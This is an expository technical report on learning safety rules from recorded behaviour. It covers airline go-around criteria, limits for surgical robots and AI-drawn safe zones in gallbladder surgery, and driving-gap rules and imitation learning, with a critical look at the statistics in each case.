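An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it is unstable below that height, airlines normally require a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and usually tries again. The table compares typical airline criteria with a simpler set that Campbell, Zaal and colleagues propose in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. A dot is one division on the cockpit display that shows how far the aircraft is from its path.

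| Item | Typical airline criteria | Proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the check | 1,000 ft on instruments, 500 ft in visual conditions | 300 ft in both |
| Speed | From 5 knots below reference speed to 10–20 above | From target speed to 10 knots above |
| Sideways deviation | At most ½ to 1 dot | Less than 1 dot |
| Vertical deviation | At most 1 dot | Less than 1 dot |
| Rate of descent | At most 1,000 ft a minute | No warning from the terrain alarm |
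| Engines | Above idle | Running above idle, ready to give power |
| Flaps, wheels and bank angle | Set for landing; wings level by 300–500 ft | Not included |

Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon about 3 percent of these. At 4 percent, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, of which about 120 would end in a go-around and about 3,880 in a landing.

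Let $u$ stand for "unstable below the required height" and $a$ for "the crew starts a go-around", with $d$ as the time allowed. The airline's rule is then

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(u \rightarrow F_{[0,d]}\, a\big).$$

Crews broke this rule in 3,880 of 4,000 unstable approaches by continuing. A program that looked for the usual response to an unstable approach would learn "continue", and its predictions of what crews do would be right 97 percent of the time.

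The algorithms from the second section would do no better. Maximum-likelihood inference can't recover a prohibition that even one demonstration violates. A soft constraint could fit the records by allowing 3.88 unstable landings per 100 approaches, but that would make the current violation rate the permitted rate. An anomaly detector trained only on the unstable approaches might well flag the 120 crews who obeyed the rule, because their behavior was unusual.

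The rule the program learns also depends on the airline. A couple of airlines told the Foundation off the record that their crews went around after nearly every unstable approach. From their records, the same program would learn that crews should go around when an approach is unstable.

### Drift or an over-strict rule

One reading of these figures is that pilots have drifted from a sound rule. Nearly every unstable approach ends in an ordinary landing, so breaking the rule comes to seem acceptable, an example of normalisation of deviance.

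Accident figures suggest that unstable approaches are more dangerous. Blajev and Curtis cite a 16-year study of runway excursions (aircraft running off the side or end of a runway), which found that 48 percent of landing excursions followed unstable approaches. If 4 percent of approaches are unstable, an excursion is about 22 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 11 for a Boeing analysis of overruns, in which 68 percent followed stable approaches. These ratios are rough because the accidents and the 4 percent figure come from different sets of flights.

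The Foundation's best-known figure, that go-arounds could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, is weaker. It comes from multiplying the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83 percent of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided. But excursions make up only 33 percent of all accidents, so applying the 83 percent to them alone gives 27 percent. The higher figure requires go-arounds to be equally effective against other landing accidents, as one analysis cited in the report suggests.

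Alternatively, the written criteria may be stricter than safety requires. Going around has its own risks, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. In the almost 500,000 flights that the Foundation's project examined, crews went around on 290 of every 100,000 approaches. If they went around on every unstable approach, that number would rise to about 4,170. At the same one-in-ten rate, potentially hazardous go-arounds would increase from 29 to 417, although crews might handle them better with more practice.

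The rules are also inconsistent. The Foundation's older guidance requires an aircraft on a straight instrument-guided approach to be stable by 500 feet in clear weather, but allows an aircraft circling to land to keep turning until 300 feet. A pilot could reasonably conclude that correcting a deviation at 400 feet is safe in both cases.

### What pilots said about their decisions

The Foundation commissioned a consultancy, the Presage Group, to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. Presage surveyed 2,340 pilots online and asked each to recall either their last unstable landing or their last go-around. It randomly assigned one of the two to pilots who had experienced both, so that differences between the answers would not simply reflect differences between the pilots.

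These pilots rated the instability as riskier when recalling a go-around (4.2 on a six-point scale) than when recalling an unstable landing (2.4). They also scored higher for go-arounds on seven of nine measures of awareness, such as a gut feeling for threats. Blajev and Curtis conclude that low awareness leads pilots to underestimate the risk and continue the approach.

The survey can't establish that conclusion, because it randomised which event each pilot recalled, not the conditions on the day. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear (20 percent, against 13 percent of the unstable landings), poor visibility of the runway surroundings (19 against 10) and a contaminated runway (12 against 6). Pilots may have felt more threatened because the threat was greater. If so, they were distinguishing dangerous approaches from mild ones, a judgement the written rule does not allow. The events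 were also about three years old on average, and a safe landing may have made the approach seem less risky in memory.

Other answers fit the drift reading better. Pilots who had landed tended to agree that they should not have made that decision (4.2 out of 6, against 1.4 for those who had gone around), but they mostly described the landing as normal.

Managers knew little about how often crews across the industry comply with the rule. Of the 128 in the main analysis, 34 offered an estimate, and their average was 20 percent, about seven times the real figure. Few of the managers who visited the survey site completed the survey, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the issue than most.

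The Foundation's recommendations address both readings. To counter drift, the Foundation advises airlines to set targets for compliance, follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and install automatic alerts. To make the rule more realistic, it advises them to drop criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches and to allow for the runway and weather. The project drafted new guidelines, but its review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted them.

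### Simulator tests of a lower limit

Researchers at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tested whether crews could safely decide later in the approach whether to go around. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, reports the first experiment, in which 36 airline pilots made more than 3,000 landings in simulators of three airliners. Each run began 500, 300 or 100 feet above the ground, often too fast, too high or off to one side. The pilots had to land every time, even if they would normally have gone around. A landing counted as good if the aircraft touched down between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the start of the runway, close to the centreline, while descending at no more than 6 feet a second.

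Pilots could mostly correct the aircraft from 500 or 300 feet, but not from 100. However, the largest deviations were 1.5 dots at 500 feet and only half a dot at 300. A second experiment, with 24 other pilots, made the comparison fairer by using deviations of up to one dot at both heights. In the combined data, Campbell and colleagues found that deviations at 500 or 300 feet shifted the average touchdown by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways. Deviations at 100 feet shifted it by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways.

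Averages can hide risky landings. In the first experiment, large deviations at 500 feet barely changed the average touchdown but produced more outliers. Campbell and colleagues warn that these outliers could mean a higher risk of leaving the runway.

The same 24 pilots then tried the proposed criteria in a third experiment. Below 500 feet, the simulator pushed the aircraft off its path or speed, and crews could land or go around. They went around in 416 of 768 runs. Some landings broke the proposed speed limit by a knot or two but were indistinguishable from stable ones. Afterwards, half the pilots wanted to change the 300-foot height, and 10 found the criteria unacceptable. Many asked for a check on engine power, which the researchers added to the final version.

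Under the final proposal, crews check the criteria at 1,000 and 500 feet, correct any deviation, and go around if the aircraft still does not meet the criteria at 300 feet. This is close to a machine-checkable safety specification, although it came from experiments and expert judgement rather than from mining routine flight data.

It is unclear whether one set of limits suits all weather. According to the paper's discussion, wind had the strongest influence on touchdown in the second experiment, but according to its conclusions, wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the aircraft. The simulators also left out passengers and schedules, which can put pressure on pilots to land. In the first experiment, the pilots flying thought 33 percent of their landings should have been go-arounds, far above the go-around rate in airline service. The deliberately difficult runs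 explain part of the difference, and the lack of pressure to land may explain some of it too.

### What would decide between the readings

Flight data could help to settle whether the criteria for a stable approach are too strict. Analysts would need to grade each approach by how far it departed from the criteria, instead of labelling it stable or unstable, and then compare landings on the same runway in similar weather. If mildly unstable approaches led to no more long, hard or off-centre landings than stable ones, the criteria would be too strict for those approaches. The comparison would have to include extreme landings as well as the average.

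Analysts would also need to know what happened after go-arounds from similar positions, because an unstable landing can be riskier than a stable one and still be safer than going around.

Drift implies that crews once followed the rule more often, or that they now continue from worse positions than before. Organisations that had tracked compliance told the Foundation that it had long stayed between 3 and 5 percent. This shows no recent decline, but any drift could have happened before they started tracking.

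If the airlines with nearly full compliance have fewer bad landings than similar airlines, and not correspondingly more dangerous go-arounds, the rule is probably sound. Both readings could also be partly right, if crews are right to ignore the rule on mild deviations but not on severe ones.

### Learning from flights that go well

Flight data monitoring was designed to find failures, but airliners now crash so rarely that there are few failures to study. Samu and Kiernan put the fatal accident rate at about 0.5 per million flights, down from 5 or 6 in the 1970s. They and others want airlines to study ordinary flights to learn what pilots do right, an approach called learning from all operations.

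A striking estimate often accompanies this argument. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the US pilots' union, a NASA team calculates that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributes. It gives two of the inputs: 629,000 successful flights per accident between 2007 and 2016, and pilots managing a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. The third input must be the share of accidents that involve human error. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, put this at up to 80 percent, which reproduces the total:

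$$\frac{629{,}000 \times 0.20}{0.80} = 157{,}250.$$

Samu and Kiernan give a range of 70 to 80 percent. At 70 percent the result rises to about 180,000, because fewer accidents then count as human error.

The number counts flights on which pilots dealt with a malfunction. It equals the number of accidents prevented only if every malfunction would otherwise have ended in an accident, which is implausible because airliners carry backup systems and a malfunction may affect only a spare instrument. The estimate of accidents prevented depends entirely on the share of malfunctions that would have caused one, and nobody has measured that share. If it was one in 1,000, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed, but if it was one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two.

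BALPA, the British pilots' union, argues that the true figure is probably far higher, because 157,000 covers only malfunctions. But Samu and Kiernan say the 20 percent covers malfunctions and other abnormal situations, so it may already include some of what BALPA wants to add.

The same arithmetic can make pilots look bad. KUNC's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) reports that a group advising an FAA committee found manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. Dividing 629,000 × 0.25 by 0.80 gives about 197,000 flights with such an error for every accident involving human error. Most of those errors were harmless, as most of the malfunctions may have been.

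A more useful product of this programme is a method for finding procedures that don't work. Stewart and Matthews, in *Resilient Strategies in Commercial Aviation*, compared radar tracks with a published arrival route into Dallas Fort Worth airport. Aircraft were supposed to cross one point at 11,000 feet, but many crossed at 10,000 or 12,000. The tracks didn't show why, so the researchers searched pilots' written safety reports for the name of the point. One crew reported that climbing traffic had triggered a collision warning as they descended to 11,000 feet there, which suggested that controllers were moving aircraft to keep them apart.

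A later version of the procedure raised the crossing height to 12,000 feet. Stewart and Matthews take this as a sign that the deviations from the old height may have been necessary. They did not have the airlines' records of collision warnings, so they couldn't test whether crossing at 12,000 feet was safer. The change supports only one of the two common deviations, crossing at 12,000 feet, and doesn't suggest that 10,000 feet was a good choice.

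Samu and Kiernan propose analysing data during the flight, so that software could warn a crew whose approach was becoming unstable. Its designers would have to decide when it should recommend a go-around. Software that used the airline's written criteria would recommend one on thousands of approaches that crews now continue to landing, while software trained on what crews usually do would almost never recommend one.

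## Motion data and video from surgery

Unlike airlines, which can state their rule for abandoning a landing in numbers, surgeons seldom have numerical limits for how they move their instruments, such as how far a robot's gripper may open while it carries tissue. In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) searched recordings of robot motion for such limits. They reasoned that although surgeons differ in style, everyone who performs the same step safely should stay within the same bounds.

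### Limits for each gesture

The task was debridement, the removal of dead or damaged tissue from a wound, with small blocks standing in for the tissue. Five people operated a Raven II research robot from a console and produced ten fault-free runs. None had used the console before, and each had 30 minutes to get used to it. The limits therefore describe how beginners move blocks in fault-free runs.

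The method has three steps:

1. Cut each run into gestures, such as grabbing the block, lifting it, carrying it to a receptacle and dropping it. An algorithm does this by grouping similar positions of the robot's joints, once someone has told it how many gestures to expect.
2. For each gesture, find the highest and lowest gripper position and opening angle in the fault-free runs.
3. In a new run, identify the current gesture and give a warning when a value leaves its range.

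With $x$ for a measurement, $g$ for the current gesture, and $m_k$ and $M_k$ for the lowest and highest values recorded during gesture $k$, each rule has the form

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(g = k \rightarrow m_k \leq x \leq M_k\big).$$

This is a tight template like those in the second section, with a separate pair of blanks for each gesture. Errors in the first step carry over into the rule. The gestures the algorithm identified overlapped with the true ones by 75 percent, and its worst average error in timing a change of gesture was 76 video frames, about two and a half seconds.

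The researchers replayed good runs with faults added to find out whether breaking a limit led to harm. They made the gripper jump to a new position or forced it to a different angle, and used a camera to check independently whether the task failed.

| Fault | Runs | Failures | Failures preceded by a warning | False warnings | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 20 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 s |
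| Dropped block | 16 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14.4 s |

A broken limit preceded all 16 failures, but the monitor also gave a warning in 9 of the 20 successful runs. Loosening the limits by one standard deviation removed all but one of these false warnings. The monitor still caught every dropped block, but it missed all ten failures caused by jumps. The safe runs alone could not have shown which margin was better. The warning times depend on the faults the researchers chose, and a surgeon's slip might give less warning.

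### One grip in two gestures

In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) repeated the block task in a simulator with 651 added faults. Their results show why a limit has to depend on the gesture.

When a short fault forced the gripper open to between 1.1 and 1.2 radians (about 65 degrees) while it was carrying the block, the block fell in 113 of 121 runs. The gripper has to open about that far at the receptacle to release the block. Short faults that kept the gripper nearly closed, at 0.3 to 0.8 radians, made the robot drop the block in only 2 of 72 runs, but longer ones, which could last into the drop-off, prevented a proper release in 94 of 96.

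With $a$ for the angle and $d$ for the time allowed, the two rules are roughly

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{carrying} \rightarrow a \leq 0.8\big) \quad \text{and} \quad G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{at the receptacle} \rightarrow F_{[0,d]}(a > 1.0)\big).$$

A single range for the whole task would have to include both the open and closed gripper positions, so it would allow the movement that drops the block.

The 0.8-radian limit comes from failures that the researchers caused on purpose. In the 2019 experiment, opening the gripper slightly beyond the recorded range did not drop the block, so the range was tighter than safety required and partly reflected how five people happened to grip. Even 0.8 is not a sharp boundary, since short faults at 0.9 to 1.0 radians dropped the block in only 61 of 108 runs. The limit is also specific to this block, since a thin needle would slip out at a much smaller angle.

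### Detecting errors during the task

Yasar and Alemzadeh also replaced the recorded ranges with neural networks. One network identifies the gesture, and a second, trained for that gesture, judges whether the motion is erroneous. For suturing, they used 39 runs from JIGSAWS, a public dataset of surgeons of varying skill practising on a da Vinci research robot. They watched the videos and marked 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous, using a checklist of faults such as repeated attempts, a dropped needle or a needle holder out of view. The detector therefore learned the checklist's rules rather than inferring limits from what surgeons avoided.

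The table compares this detector with one that ignores gestures. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random erroneous sample a higher error score than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Detector | F1 | AUC | Average timing | Errors caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
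| Suturing | Uses gestures | 0.76 | 0.81 | 57 ms late | 44% |
| Suturing | Ignores gestures | 0.72 | 0.71 | 221 ms early | 35% |
| Block transfer | Uses gestures | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1,693 ms late | 28% |
| Block transfer | Ignores gestures | 0.73 | 0.74 | 457 ms late | 39% |

Identifying the gesture made the detector more accurate but slower. By the paper's definition, the values of 57 and 1,693 milliseconds mean that the detector flagged the error after it had happened, although the abstract calls these values "reaction time" windows, which sounds like time to act. The timing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about one second for suturing and nearly six seconds for block transfer.

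Accuracy depended heavily on the gesture. The AUC was 0.93 for two suturing gestures in which the usual error was an instrument out of view, and 0.50, no better than guessing, for positioning the needle. Losing sight of an instrument could plausibly harm a patient, but these data come from a practice bench, so they can't show how often it does.

### Robots that imitate surgeons

A robot can also learn the task itself from demonstrations. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot SRT-H, trained this way, had completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon's help. The organs were outside the animals' bodies, so the test involved no bleeding and no risk to a patient. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent.

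Imitation training, like SafeQIL, produces a policy but no readable rule, so an engineer who wants a machine-checkable limit still has to write it by hand.

### Safe zones drawn by surgeons

In keyhole gallbladder removal, the most feared error is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct, the small duct that drains the gallbladder. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97 percent of them primarily to a visual illusion. Motion data would not reveal this mistake, because the surgeon may cut the wrong duct with perfect technique.

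GoNoGoNet is a neural network that colours the video image to show where cutting is safe ("Go") and where it is dangerous ("No-Go"). In *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020) trained it on 2,627 images from 290 operations. Four surgeons annotated the images. According to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, three marked the zones and the fourth checked them. The Go zone lies close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, while the No-Go zone lies deeper, towards the main bile duct and the vessels entering the liver.

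The rule here comes from asking experts, who answer by drawing. A surgeon may be able to outline a dangerous area but not explain how to recognise it, so annotation can capture some tacit knowledge.

Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform for the guidance of safe laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, compared the network with the consensus of six other surgeons on 47 new images. F1 here measures how much the network's zone overlaps the surgeons'.

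| Test | Go zone, F1 | No-Go zone, F1 | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators (Madani and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 94–95% |
| Outside panel (Laplante and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 92% |

The last column looks impressive mainly because most of each image belongs to neither zone. On the new images, the network found only 52 percent of the area that the panel considered safe. This error is cautious, but a surgeon may stop consulting a guide that leaves out nearly half of the safe area.

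Annotators can also have information that the surgeon lacked during the operation. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* describes a danger zone bounded by a line between anatomical landmarks. One landmark is hidden before dissection, so the annotators used images taken after the dissection was complete to help estimate its position.

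Surgeons' behaviour can also influence what a network learns from annotations. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer network on the same collection of images, 94 percent of which show instruments. Experienced surgeons mostly put their cutting instruments where cutting is safe, so the network learned to treat an instrument as a sign of safety. Between pairs of video frames that differed mainly in the position of the instruments, the predicted zones overlapped by 0.87 on average and by only 0.67 in the worst video.

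Lighting had a similar effect. Simulating a brighter light on the predicted safe zone changed 5 percent of the "dangerous" pixels to "safe". Training with random changes in lighting reduced this to 1.5 percent. Pasting pictures of instruments at random positions in the training images raised the average overlap to 0.91.

The network and the mining algorithms both rely on the assumption that experts go where it is safe. If a trainee holds the instrument in the wrong place, that assumption fails, and the predicted safe zone may follow the instrument. Protserov and colleagues have not yet tested for this in trainees' operations. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because its images come from the same kind of expert surgery as the training images.

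### The critical view of safety

Surgeons also have a written rule for this operation. Before applying the first clip, they should establish the critical view of safety, which has three criteria:

- $C_1$: they have cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
- $C_2$: they have separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver bed.
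- $C_3$: they can see two, and only two, structures entering the gallbladder.

With $k$ for "the surgeon applies the first clip", the rule is

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(k \rightarrow C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge C_3\big).$$

The logic is simple, but judging whether each criterion is met takes an expert, and experts disagree. The surgical society SAGES says earlier research groups used inconsistent labels, often from few annotators or non-experts. It therefore organised a competition with a shared set of 1,000 videos from 54 institutions, described in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025). Three raters from a pool of 20 judged each video. Raters first had to match an expert consensus on at least 75 percent of their answers in a training course, according to *MOSaiC* (2023), which describes the annotation software.

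Even these raters often disagreed. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports their votes on the 700 training videos. In 464 videos, or 66 percent, all three raters agreed on whether the surgeon had achieved the full view. In 146 only one of the three accepted the view, and in 90 two did.

The label on a disputed video therefore depends partly on who happened to rate it. Suppose 8 of the 20 experts would accept a particular view. If three are drawn at random, the chance that at least two of them accept it is

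$$\frac{\binom{8}{2}\binom{12}{1} + \binom{8}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{392}{1140} \approx 0.34.$$

About a third of panels would call the view sufficient, although most of the pool would reject it.

This matters for a system that tells surgeons whether they may clip. Xiang and colleagues set such a system to wrongly approve at most 10 percent of insufficient views on average. It approved 8 (21 percent) of the 39 test videos that one rater had accepted but the majority had rejected. They prove that greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem under their model of how panels vote. A system that knew how many of the 20 experts would accept each view would make more of its permitted errors on disputed videos than any other system with the same average error rate, because those videos look most like sufficient ones.

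A stricter threshold, chosen to protect the disputed cases, reduced the wrong approvals to 2 of 39. But the system then approved 10 percent of the sufficient views in time, down from 35 percent, and about half of the views it approved were still insufficient.

Small trials during live surgery have produced much better figures. Cosma and colleagues describe a network that matched the operating surgeon's judgment in 39 of 40 planned operations. But the surgeon's opinion is a weak standard. Xiang and colleagues cite video reviews in which surgeons often believed they had achieved the view when they had not. The surgeon judged the view missing in only six of the 40 operations, so the trial barely tested whether the network would detect a failure.

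### Few injuries to learn from

Major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15 to 0.36 percent of these operations, according to Cosma and colleagues, so 1,000 typical videos would contain between one and four. Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) collected 11 videos of operations with an injury and ran GoNoGoNet on them. Cosma and colleagues report that instruments touched tissue outside the Go zone more often in these videos than in 11 control operations. This is some evidence that the zones relate to real danger. However, some of the contacts that caused an injury were inside the Go zone, and nobody knows whether the surgeons would have acted differently if they had seen the zones.

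None of the 39 studies of anatomy or safety models that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail showed a reduction in injuries. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 31,000 operations to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3 to 0.15 percent.

The recordings also don't capture what surgeons were worried about. Severe inflammation can make it unsafe to keep dissecting towards the critical view, and a surgeon who recognises this may stop and remove only part of the gallbladder. The video shows the change of plan but not the sign that prompted it. Researchers could ask the surgeon afterwards, but surgeons leave out steps when they describe their own operations.

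## Driving records and learned drivers

Researchers have far more recorded driving than recorded surgery, and many of the limits drivers should observe are already in the traffic code. Researchers can also train a program on the recordings, then have it drive in a simulator to see whether it crashes.

### Limits fitted to recorded drivers

Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, fitted STL templates to 556 recordings of cars approaching one intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They checked the quality of the data but did not otherwise select the drivers. Their simplest template, $G_{[0,T]}(v < \nu)$, requires the car's speed $v$ to stay below a fitted value $\nu$ from time 0 to $T$. The fitted value was 25.5 m/s (57 mph), while the posted limit was 15.6 m/s (35 mph).

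Because the fit is tight, one very fast driver could have set the limit for all 556. Sohani and colleagues wanted to know what a human driver might do, so that an automated car following behind could prepare for it. They did not intend the result as a safety limit, and they distinguish traffic rules, which drivers can be fined for breaking, from traffic norms, which are common practice.

They also fitted a template for red lights. With $d$ for the distance to the intersection in metres and $t$ for the seconds since the light turned red, one fitted version is

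$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{red} \wedge d < 19.5 \wedge t > 7.5 \rightarrow v < 10\big).$$

A car at 10 m/s and 19.5 metres can still stop in time by braking at about 2.6 m/s², so the numbers are plausible. But a car that drove through the red light at 9 m/s would also satisfy the formula. The template limits speed but has no term for entering the intersection, and fitting cannot add one.

The researchers then generated trajectories that broke the fitted formulas, labelled them "non-human", and trained neural networks to distinguish them from the recordings, which the networks did correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Sohani and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy, because the generated cars could switch from hard braking to hard acceleration within half a second. The networks also learned to recognize human driving rather than safe driving, and much human driving is dangerous.

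Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, looked for a different kind of limit: how quickly drivers let themselves approach another car. They assumed that safe drivers never put themselves where a collision is unavoidable. If $m$ is the room left between two cars, a simplified version of their rule is

$$\dot m \geq -p\,m,$$

where $\dot m$ is the rate at which the room changes and $p$ is a number fitted to the demonstrations. With $p = 0.5$ per second, a driver with 40 metres of room may close in at up to 20 m/s, but with 10 metres left the maximum is 5 m/s. A larger $p$ describes a bolder driver. The actual method applies this idea twice, because the pedals change a car's speed first and the distance only afterwards.

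Leung and colleagues specified the failure set themselves, as an ellipse around the other car, and learned only how drivers keep out of it. This rules out the confusion Qadri and colleagues described between the failure set and the backward reachable tube. Leung and colleagues then calculated which states are unsafe if the other driver does the worst thing the learned rule permits. The usual calculation assumes the worst thing physically possible, so it classifies driving beside a car in the next lane as unsafe.

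Over a two-second horizon, the learned rule marked 9.8 percent of the states as unsafe, slightly fewer than the 10.9 percent marked by the usual calculation. On recordings from the US 101 highway in Los Angeles, which contain no collisions, both versions marked some moments as unsafe, though fewer than 5 percent, and gave the riskiest moments almost the same scores. Leung and colleagues did not test the learned rule in a car that acts on it, and they acknowledge that its assurances fail if the other driver behaves worse than the demonstrators did.

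### Fitting a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the company Mobileye derived from physics. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$, takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The formula is explicit, but someone has to choose the parameters, and several groups have tried to take them from recorded traffic.

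Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives a rule of thumb from German driving schools: 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the rear car doesn't accelerate, these values require a gap of

$$24 + 112.5 - 56.25 \approx 80 \text{ metres}.$$

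The German recommendation, half the speed in km/h converted to metres, is only 54 metres at that speed, and many drivers leave less.

Suppose an algorithm holds the other values fixed and fits $b_{\max}$ to a driver who follows 30 metres behind. It returns about 4.2 m/s², as if the car in front could never brake harder than that. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at 12 m/s². If the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s², they would collide with a speed difference of about 16 m/s. If the follower also braked at 8 m/s², the cars would stop 6 metres apart. The recorded gap doesn't show whether the driver is counting on braking as hard as the car in front or has never needed to brake in an emergency.

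SafeCast estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles, partly to make RSS less conservative. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, also calibrates RSS on recorded driving. Such estimates reflect how hard people braked in the recordings, and people in ordinary traffic seldom brake as hard as they can.

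Hassanin, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, tested a version of RSS with a shorter safe distance on dangerous events as well as normal driving. They built it into two automatic controllers and replayed 6,146 car-following scenarios from a study of drivers in Shanghai, including 223 that were safety-critical. The modified rule made 88 percent of the critical events less severe. The average minimum time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide at their current speeds, rose from about 1.6 seconds with human drivers to 3.4 seconds with one controller and 4.1 with the other. These results are stronger evidence for the shorter distance than a close match to ordinary gaps would be, because they compare outcomes in dangerous situations.

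### How often drivers break the limits

UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, used drones to measure the gaps between vehicles on motorways. Its *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024) counts gaps under two seconds as critical, a cutoff slightly above the recommended 1.8 seconds. On two-lane sections, more than 60 percent of gaps in the left lane were critical, compared with 23 percent in the right lane, and 28 percent of left-lane gaps were under one second. A log-mining program trained on the left lane would therefore learn a much shorter "safe" distance than one trained on the right lane of the same road.

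Accident figures don't show whether the left-lane drivers are wrong to keep short gaps. Insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022, about 30 percent. Yet on three-lane sections, critical gaps in the left lane were more common at ordinary control points (52 percent) than at accident black spots (43 percent). Other differences between the places could explain this, such as how often traffic suddenly stops. Like unstable approaches in aviation, short gaps can be a leading cause of accidents even though the vast majority end harmlessly.

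Other measurements describe the size of violations. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that recorded drivers violated the German safety-distance rule by about 10 percent on average. That average could come from many drivers who are slightly too close or from a few who tailgate. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) reports average gaps of 18 to 30 metres in four datasets, at average speeds of only about 6 to 7 m/s. A safety limit depends on the shortest gaps, which can't be determined from averages, even when those averages seem ample.

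Compliance also varies with place. *SinD 2.0* (2026) is a set of drone recordings from intersections with traffic signals in several Chinese cities. Xi'an had the highest rate of potential wrong-way driving in the dataset, at 4.28 percent of motor vehicles. Algorithms that need violation-free demonstrations could not infer the ban on wrong-way driving from these records.

### Copying drivers without stating a rule

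In imitation learning, a neural network learns to predict what the recorded driver did next, and then drives by acting on its own predictions. Like most systems that learn from driving records, the network doesn't produce a rule, and it may behave as if it had learned one when it has learned something else.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described one way this happens in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a light on the dashboard that comes on when the driver brakes:

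1. A camera records the road and the dashboard, and the network learns to predict from each picture whether the driver is braking.
2. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes. The light comes on and stays on while the driver keeps braking.
3. The light therefore predicts braking better than the pedestrian does, since it is on whatever the driver is braking for. The network learns to brake when the light is on.
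4. The network now drives the car. A pedestrian steps out, but the light is off because the car isn't braking yet. The network doesn't brake, so the light never comes on.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 pictures, and the driver brakes ten times for ten pictures each. If the dashboard brake light lags by one picture, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first picture of each braking episode and the first picture after the episode ends. With 20 errors, the rule is 98 percent accurate, but a car that started with its brakes off and followed the rule would never brake. A network that could not see the dashboard might score worse on the recordings but drive much better.

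De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and video games by showing the network the previous action. To correct it, they trained a policy that could work with different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by running the policy. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped. The same confusion could arise in a plant log, where a valve's position changes just after an operator's command and so predicts the commands that follow.

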